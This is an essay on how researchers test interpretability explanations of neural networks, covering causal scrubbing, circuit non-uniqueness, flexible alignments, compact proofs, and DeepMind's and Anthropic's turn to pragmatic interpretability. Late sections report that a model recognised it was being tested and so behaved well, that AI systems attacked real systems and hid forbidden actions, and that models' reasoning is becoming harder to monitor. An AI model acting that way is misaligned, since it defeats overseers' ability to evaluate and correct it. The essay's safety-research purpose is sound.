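One test used a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the researchers' account, three attention heads pass on the important information. Two check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and begins with an opening one, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens. When the researchers also specified how one group of heads gets its information, the account scored 84% or 88%, depending on the group. When they specified this for both groups, it scored 72%.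 A more detailed account allows more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

The method also exposed gaps in the simple account of induction heads, in which one head marks the previous token and another searches for it. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, this account recovered only 35% of the performance on web text where repetition is likely to help. The score rose to 86% after the researchers expanded the account to include comparisons of three tokens in a row and several other routes for information. The simple account explains how such heads continue repeated random tokens, but it leaves out much of what they do with ordinary text.

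An account can score well without being true. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing gives the same result whether a component detects one or the other. An account can also score too well because it omits parts that worsen the network's performance on the chosen inputs, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add whatever detail would change the score most.

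Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, wrote in a comment under the post that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. He thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. In another comment, a researcher who had scrubbed the trigonometric account of modular addition reported that it held up quite well. The two comments are compatible, because the network that adds modulo 113 is a toy model and Shlegeris's claim excluded those.

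### Systems with a known mechanism

Researchers can also test their methods on a system that people already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) uses the MOS 6502, a chip found in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Its 3,510 transistors are simple, and engineers know what the chip does at every level, from single transistors to the instructions of a program. Others had already mapped every connection and built a simulation of the chip. Jonas and Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to this simulation while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

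The chip's transistors were removed one at a time to test whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors mattered for only one game, but that does not make any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors carry out basic operations such as adding two digits, and a given game may or may not depend on a particular one.

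An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical kind. Jonas and Kording concluded that their methods found real structure in the data but produced nothing close to the account engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers from its registers to a unit that adds them.

Removing transistors is a form of ablation, so the result is a warning for interpretability too. Jonas and Kording note that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had performed the same operation at every step. Researchers studying how GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John narrow the task for the same reason. An engineer who suspected that certain wires hold a number waiting to be added could insert a different number and predict the new sum, much as in the test with 12. But the engineer would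 first have to think of registers and adders, and would not get that idea from lesions or a wiring map.

Researchers can also build a known mechanism into a neural network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it compares two pairs of shapes. With three shapes and four positions, it has 81 possible inputs. The network matches the intended algorithm for every swap of one intermediate value and for every combined swap of both. The combined swaps alone cover 531,441 combinations of inputs.

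In 2023 David Lindner and others at DeepMind introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. Networks made this way look little like trained ones. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes an alternative: swapping activations between inputs during training, so that the network learns to respond to the swaps as a chosen algorithm would. InterpBench, a benchmark that Rohan Gupta and others published in 2024, uses a stricter version that also trains the parts outside the intended circuit to have no effect on the output. Its transformers have known circuits and more realistic weights than Tracr's, so researchers can use them to check whether a method finds the right parts.

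If a method fails on networks trained to match a known algorithm, researchers have good reason to distrust it elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence, because ordinary training does nothing to stop parts the algorithm doesn't use from affecting the output. Even a network trained to match one algorithm may match others too.

### How many accounts pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the accounts that pass standard tests. They used networks small enough that they could try nearly every possibility. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

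They first looked for circuits by running every subset of neurons and connections alone as a separate network, and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they then listed every way to describe its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". Circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions each, or 45,543 in total.

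They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for a place where the network carries it out. They tried two algorithms for XOR:

- Check that at least one input is 1, check that they are not both 1, and combine the results.
- Check for "first but not second", check for "second but not first", and see whether either is true.

Méloux and colleagues searched all groups of neurons for alignments with a perfect score on swaps. They found 159, including some for each of the two algorithms, so the swap test did not settle which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

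As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one description of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

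These counts don't give the number of separate mechanisms. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers alone, so a working circuit plus a spare connection counted as another success. Méloux and colleagues didn't apply Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which would reject a circuit that leaves out a route the network also uses. But the counts also miss some accounts, because they left out the densest circuits in the larger searches and any description in which several neurons form one gate. Neither problem affects the result for the two XOR algorithms, because each algorithm had a perfect score on swaps.

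It is less clear whether language models have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies neuron sets like those for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and measures how much of each set is necessary and whether separate parts of it can each do the task. Such alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Language models also contain backup parts, so two circuits that can each do a task may both be real. In that case, it would be a mistake to present only one as the whole mechanism.

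### Alignments that fit anything

A learned alignment makes it easier to find an algorithm in a network, but an alignment that is too flexible can make it seem that a network contains algorithms it doesn't. The distance network gives an example with only two neurons. The account that doubles the positive part of the difference and then subtracts the difference has two intermediate values, the doubled value p and the difference e. This account failed the swap test above. Suppose we read p from neuron A as before, and read e as half of A's activation minus twice B's.

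For the inputs 5 and 3, A is 4 and B is 0, so p is 4 and e is 2, as they should be. To swap in p = 0 from the inputs 3 and 7 while keeping e at 2, we have to set A to 0 and B to −1. The network then outputs 0.5×0 + 2×(−1) = −2, as the account predicts. Every other swap works too. But no input can make B negative, because the neuron turns negative sums into zero. The wrong account passes only because the swap puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

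Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If an alignment may transform the activations of each layer in any reversible way, any algorithm for a task can match any network that does the task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
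3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some activations would make the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the alignment identify the input from the activations and look up the algorithm's values for that input. The third means that after any swap, some activations lead to the answer the algorithm predicts, and a flexible enough alignment can select them. Real networks seem to come close to meeting both conditions, though Sutter and colleagues acknowledge exceptions.

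They then tested whether training can find such alignments in practice, using reversible neural networks as the flexible alignments. On the task with four objects, rotations matched the algorithm well in the first layer and much worse in the third, which would suggest that the network carries out that step early. Flexible alignments matched it almost perfectly in every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared. They still scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. One algorithm, which keeps the first object, stayed near 50% even with flexible alignments. Further tests suggested that these alignments were not powerful enough to match it.

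The researchers also tested language models from the Pythia family on a task like the one with Mary and John. The algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. With flexible alignments, it matched models with random weights perfectly. It also matched the two smallest models, which never learn the task, though less well after training than before. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible alignment was nearly perfect at every stage. A perfect match can't show that a network carries out an algorithm if a network that can't do the task also matches perfectly. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network succeeds at the task.

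Simple alignments can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction in the activations can have the predicted effect by activating a path that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a network copies its input into neurons 1 and 3, leaves neuron 2 at zero for every input, and outputs twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3. Its output then comes entirely from neuron 3.

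A researcher then patches the average of neurons 1 and 2 from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 1. The average has to rise from 0.5 to 2.5, so both neurons rise by 2, to 3 and 2. The output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5. The researcher would conclude that the network reads its input from this average, even though neuron 1 has no effect on the output and neuron 2 normally contains no information about the input.

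Makelov and colleagues don't reject this kind of patching, but they call for further evidence that the network uses the direction. In this case, ablating both neurons on ordinary inputs would show that they make no difference.

### Narrowing the choice

One reply to these results is to restrict the alignments. If we allow only rotations, the wrong account of the distance network fails again, because the directions for p and e are not at right angles. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with the largest Pythia model, the scores for rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as we would expect if the test measures something about the model. But the restriction assumes that networks store values as directions. Some networks seem not to, and a method that assumes this can't test whether it is true. Rotations also don't guarantee that a high score is meaningful, since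 Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that, with enough neurons, they raise the score of a network with random weights too.

Testing alignments on new material seems a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it scored poorly. The theorem guarantees only that a matching alignment exists, not that anyone can learn it from examples or that it will work on new ones. They still don't consider the problem solved, because in other experiments their alignments did work on unseen inputs. Researchers can also check whether a swap leaves the activations within the range the network normally produces. This check would have exposed the wrong account of the distance network.

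A test could also demand a match at every step. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only the final answers, while full causal abstraction also covers the intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues add that anyone who leaves a component out of an account should show that it has no effect. That requirement would rule out many of their circuits, since one circuit often omits parts that another relies on. Demanding a match at every step doesn't get around Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem's alignments also cover the algorithm's intermediate values. The test is therefore only as strict as the rule for translating activations into values.

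One could also prefer the simplest account. This rules out absurd alignments, such as a lookup table for every input, and gives good reason to distrust a flexible alignment when a rotation works nearly as well. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one account in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is reason to reject a different algorithm. Sutter and colleagues add that researchers who used probes had the same argument about accuracy and complexity for years without settling it. Networks also need not be simple. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel paths, although a single procedure would be easier to describe.

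Some researchers accept that several accounts can be good enough. Physicists, for example, can describe moving bodies with Newton's forces or with an equation about energy and get the same predictions. An explanation that predicts a network's behaviour and lets people change that behaviour reliably is arguably enough. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024 partly on these grounds.

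This reply works best when the accounts agree about everything that matters to the user. Two accounts can also be compatible because one is more detailed than the other. The two XOR algorithms are not compatible in this way, because they name different intermediate steps. The choice between accounts may be unimportant for a network with four possible inputs, but it matters much more for a model that people edit or use in unfamiliar situations, because accounts that have agreed on every test so far may then disagree.

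Researchers who publish an account can at least state its assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists examples. Someone who uses activation patching assumes that the chosen components include every path that matters and that patching doesn't activate a dormant one. Backup heads show that the first assumption can be false, and Makelov and colleagues' example shows that the second can be too.

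Two conflicting algorithms survived the experiments on the XOR network, and their survival was no miracle. This counts against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that a network that generalises has exactly one correct explanation, because they held that only by a miracle could an account survive such experiments without being roughly right. They can reply that the experiments were too weak. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanatory faithfulness, a match with the network's values layer by layer, and four inputs give an account few chances to fail. The alignment that broke down on new names supports this reply, since a false account is likely to fail when tested on enough new cases.

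That defence supports the idea that demanding tests can bring researchers closer to the truth, but not the claim that only one account can pass. Several rival accounts may each be roughly right, especially if each covers only some of the network's paths. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves concede that the best explanation depends on the interpreter, which also suggests that more than one account could pass.

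## How much of a network must be explained

The rival accounts of the XOR network covered everything it does, but accounts of language models usually cover one behaviour and leave most of the model unexplained. In a 2024 essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an Anthropic researcher asked how people who can split a very large model into understandable pieces could use those pieces to understand the whole. This is hard partly because it requires deciding what would count as success.

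### Precision and measure

An explanation is accurate to some degree, by some measure and for some inputs, so saying that researchers understand a network means little without specifying all three.

An explanation of the two-neuron distance network might cover only neuron A, which subtracts the second number from the first and sets negative results to zero. For whole-number inputs from 0 to 10, this explanation gives the right output for 66 of the 121 possible pairs, or 55%. Across all pairs, its average error is 1.8 and its largest error is 10. It is enough for someone whose first number is always the larger one, but not for someone who needs a guarantee about every pair.

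Published figures have the same limits. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John sentences keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's performance, but that is an average over one kind of sentence. testingthewaters points out that one of the field's original aims was to predict harmful behaviour in untested situations, and an average over familiar text is a poor guide to behaviour there.

### Lost performance as training compute

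Researchers can put an explanation in the network's place and measure how much worse the network gets. With a sparse autoencoder, for example, they replace the activations at one layer with the reconstruction and see how far the loss rises. Many papers then report a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the replacement − original loss) / (loss with the activations set to zero − original loss)

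Suppose a model's loss is 2.1, the replacement raises it to 2.3, and setting the activations to zero raises it to 13. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/10.9, or 98%. The score is high mainly because setting the whole residual stream to zero damages the model so badly that almost any replacement does better.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq prefers to measure the damage by how much training compute a new model would need to reach the same loss as the damaged one. Loss falls more slowly as compute grows, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Suppose models of one design reach a loss of 2.6 with 1 unit of compute, 2.3 with 10 units and 2.1 with 100. The replacement that recovered 98% of the loss raised it from 2.1 to 2.3, so the model now performs like one trained with 10 units instead of 100.

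The best result Bushnaq knew of at the time came from a dictionary of 16 million items that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. When the dictionary's reconstruction replaced a single layer's activations, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of the original compute. Bushnaq guessed that most sparse autoencoders scored between 1% and 10%, also for a single layer. Tracing a circuit requires replacing several layers, which may do more damage. A small model whose weights Bushnaq and colleagues later split into parts scored about 12% on a similar measure, with all its layers replaced at once.

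This measure also makes it easier to compare models of different sizes. According to a reply on the same page, destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its predictions a great deal, while GPT-4 with only 5% of its circuits left might still predict most common words roughly correctly. The same rise in loss would then mean much more damage in the larger model.

The measure also has weaknesses. One commenter noted that it is often hard to find the right curve relating compute to loss. A good score also doesn't show that anyone understands the network, since the network's own activations reproduce it perfectly. And because the loss is an average, it can hide lost abilities. If one text in 10,000 is in Finnish, a replacement could destroy the model's ability to use Finnish with almost no effect on the loss. Bushnaq recommends that researchers talk to the damaged model to find out what it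 can no longer do.

### Proofs that use an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by what it helps someone prove. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layers. On average, the transformers are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

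All 151 networks work in much the same way. Each one's attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. With the inputs 3, 7, 10 and 12, about 92% of the attention goes to 12. The task is harder when the other inputs are close to the largest. With 11, 11, 11 and 12, only 53% goes to 12.

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove statements of the form "this network's accuracy is at least b". Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, while proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work. An explanation helps with proofs between these extremes, because the researcher can use it to skip some cases. The researcher must then assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, by setting the unexplained parts to the values that lower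 the accuracy most instead of to their averages. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

One shortcut works because an attention head takes a weighted average. Roughly speaking, if the inputs are 5, 9, 20 and 7, and the network is right both when the 9 becomes another 5 and when the 5 becomes another 9, then it is also right on the original inputs. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. Another shortcut groups all the numbers well below the largest and always assumes the most harmful number in the group.

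| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

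The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks, and the other figures are rounded to powers of two. The last column counts the numbers still needed to specify the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation gets the structure right. With no explanation, that means 64 logits for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers.

The last two rows differ in one step. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two terms that depend on the same input. When the input is small, the terms are 10 and 0, and when it is large, they are 0 and 10. The lead is always 10, but adding the minimums of the two terms guarantees only 0. Before taking the minimums, Gross and colleagues move the part of the second term that varies with the shared input into the first term, which restores the guarantee of 10. They knew where this would help because they had learned from their account of the mechanism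 which parts of the network hardly vary with which inputs.

Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, and they needed more detailed knowledge of the mechanism. Guarantees were also better when that knowledge was more accurate. For example, some proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single main pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Networks that fit this pattern more closely got better guarantees from proofs of the same length. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness of fit explained 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

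Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs as a test for any causal-mechanistic explanation, because the test rewards accuracy and simplicity together. The printout of every activation is perfectly accurate but explains nothing, and it does poorly on this test because a proof based on it is the brute-force proof in the first row.

### Errors that add up

Gross and colleagues had trouble shortening the proofs further. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and replacing the finished table with its main pattern causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately avoids multiplying them out, but they then had to allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. This made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

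Worst-case error can grow much faster than typical error. A hundred errors of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but they could add up to 10. Ruling out 10 requires a reason why the errors don't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, because the errors are noise. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead. This may be unavoidable for a large language model with many layers, but it gives up the worst-case guarantee that made the method attractive.

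Later studies have extended the method to harder tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies the MLP layer in networks that do modular addition and describes its neurons as performing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin slices. For a layer with 512 neurons, a residual stream of 128 numbers and 12,769 inputs, checking every input takes about 840 million operations. The goal is to compute a bound in about as many operations as there are weights and inputs combined, which here is roughly 80,000. By this standard, a new finding about the layer counts as progress only if it shortens the description.

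*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that proofs for modular addition and similar tasks again gave better bounds when the explanation was more detailed. It identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main obstacle for larger models, and suggests starting from crosscoders, which are dictionaries whose features are shared by several layers, because a proof then has fewer separate sets of features to connect. So far, the evidence supports compact proofs as a definition of a good explanation more than as a practical test for large models. Gross and colleagues report that their proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the networks, and that they could not shorten the part about copying.

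### Whether a short account exists

These methods can favor a short explanation only if one exists. Mechanistic interpretability rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the principle of explanatory optimism and consider it necessary for the field's success.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that large AI models are complex systems, which may not have a short explanation. In weather, for example, the physics of each parcel of air is simple, but no short formula predicts next week's rain. Successes in explaining networks trained on modular addition don't resolve this objection, because that task has a short solution.

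Bushnaq hopes for less than a complete description, and compares present knowledge of GPT-4 to a 17th-century scholar's knowledge of a Toyota Corolla. A description of every plate and cable would not help the scholar much, because the scholar first needs to learn how a combustion engine works. For a language model, the equivalent would be a sketch of a program that could hold a conversation and that Bushnaq could write by hand, without training.

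Several commenters doubted that such a sketch exists. One expected a short account to be disappointing and an illuminating one to be tremendously complex. Another suspected that every transformer consists of a vast number of rough rules, except where the task has a simple solution. They discussed testing this on TinyStories models, small transformers trained on children's stories. One of these has a single layer and 21 million weights. It writes passable childish English but loses track of the plot within a paragraph, and one commenter believed it mostly uses statistics about two or three consecutive words. Someone who understood all of it might still learn little about GPT-4. Another commenter guessed that converting a model of this size into ordinary code would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes.

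Another reply was that the account should be compared in length with the record of every calculation the network makes on all of its training text, which is vastly longer than the list of its weights. After learning that a spark ignites petrol, the scholar could follow the Corolla's motion frame by frame, but would still have to make the story short enough to hold in mind. This standard is easier to meet, since an account could be much too long for one person to read and still compress the network's behaviour a great deal.

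The conjecture is probably true of some things a network learns and false of others. A model that can name the capitals of 200 countries must store 200 answers, because no rule would produce them. The procedure for looking them up might still be simple, just as a short program can search a huge database. The cases in between are unresolved. For example, no one has yet shown whether a model uses a few general steps or thousands of special rules to judge whether an argument is convincing.

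### Two teams change course

These doubts have changed what researchers try to do. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safe development of very capable AI and measure its progress by experiments. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reported that Nanda saw no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI models are thinking, because of technical and practical barriers.

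In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model had behaved perfectly in a safety evaluation, partly because it recognised that it was being tested, and researchers wanted to know how it would behave if it did not. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, was more effective for this than more complex methods, and it did not require a full account of the model.

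Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Most of its work is now meant to help safety research immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

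One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring a model's activations could catch problems that its written reasoning doesn't reveal. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Interpretability can help investigators find out why a model acted as it did.

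Neither team has shown that full understanding is impossible. Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than feasibility, while Nanda's are about both.

### The case for aiming at full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher who works on sparse circuits, defends the older aim. It argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, and that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests. The first point is strongest for safety evaluations, where an honest model and one that has recognised it is being tested can give the same answers.

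A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its foreseeable uses. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, least of all before they had the theories, and that they might have worked on something else if they had considered only plans that would produce useful results within ten years. This is a good argument for letting some researchers follow their curiosity, but it is weaker as advice to a team that expects very capable models soon.

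The pragmatic approach also has a measurement problem. Researchers usually can't test directly whether their work makes future AI safer, so they choose a substitute task that they can score today. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind post, argues that the team doesn't explain how researchers would notice when the substitute has stopped tracking the real goal. Its example is the same Claude evaluation, where a misalignment rate of 0%, taken at face value, would have suggested that the goal had been reached. The researchers were suspicious of that score, but a less striking one might not have alerted them.

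### The whole or a part

Cammarata thinks that a whole network may be easier to understand than only the parts people care about most. *I Can See Everything* quotes him comparing the work to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where each solved part limits what the rest can be. Suppose a neuron seems to represent Texas. If neurons for Dallas and Houston feed into it, and it raises the logit for "Austin", the label gains support. If it affects only neurons about barbecue, the label needs to be narrower.

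He also warns against starting with a broad concept such as deception and searching for it among neurons that nobody has identified. Deceptive behaviour probably depends on many smaller parts, and their details may matter for safety. Someone with a map of the network could see which parts were involved. Cammarata calls it highly speculative that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what people need.

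Some evidence fits the comparison with a crossword. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of acceptable explanations, though widening the network greatly increased it. But a crossword also has printed clues, which are independent of the answers already filled in. Labels for neighbouring neurons could support one another and all be slightly wrong, so researchers still need to test them by changing activations and predicting the result.

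Nanda's worry about combinations of neurons would apply even if every neuron had a label. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that is part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. GPT-2 XL is a small model by current standards, but its 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and harmful behaviour might involve three or more neurons.

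Cammarata's approach partly addresses this problem. A combination can affect what the model does only through later neurons, attention heads or the logits. A researcher who had explained all of those correctly would already have found the combination as the input that activates some later part, without listing 47 billion pairs. Like Tigges and colleagues' method, though, this fails if the combination occurs only on rare inputs that nobody studied.

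### How much each purpose requires

The disagreement is easier to judge for one purpose at a time. A company that wants to monitor a model for one known kind of misbehaviour needs a signal in the activations that reliably accompanies it. The company doesn't have to know how the signal arises, but it must test the signal on new cases and keep testing it, because training may change how the model represents the behaviour. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a real system needs a causal account of that episode, with experiments showing that changing the supposed cause would have changed the action. This account can leave out what the model does on other inputs.

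A good answer to Bushnaq's question about how a model can talk at all would instead give general principles. It might not mention most of the model's neurons, just as a book on engines need not describe any particular car. A detailed list of neurons without such principles would not answer the question.

The most demanding goal is enumerative safety, which some people hope to achieve by describing every part of a model and checking that none is dangerous. One well-tested harmful circuit is enough to show that a model is dangerous, but showing that it has none requires explaining the whole model, including what it does on rare inputs. A replacement that performs only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute would be inadequate, because it has lost much of what the other 90% added, possibly including dangerous abilities. Removing the remaining doubt would take a worst-case guarantee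 like those of Gross and colleagues, which researchers can so far prove only for very small networks.
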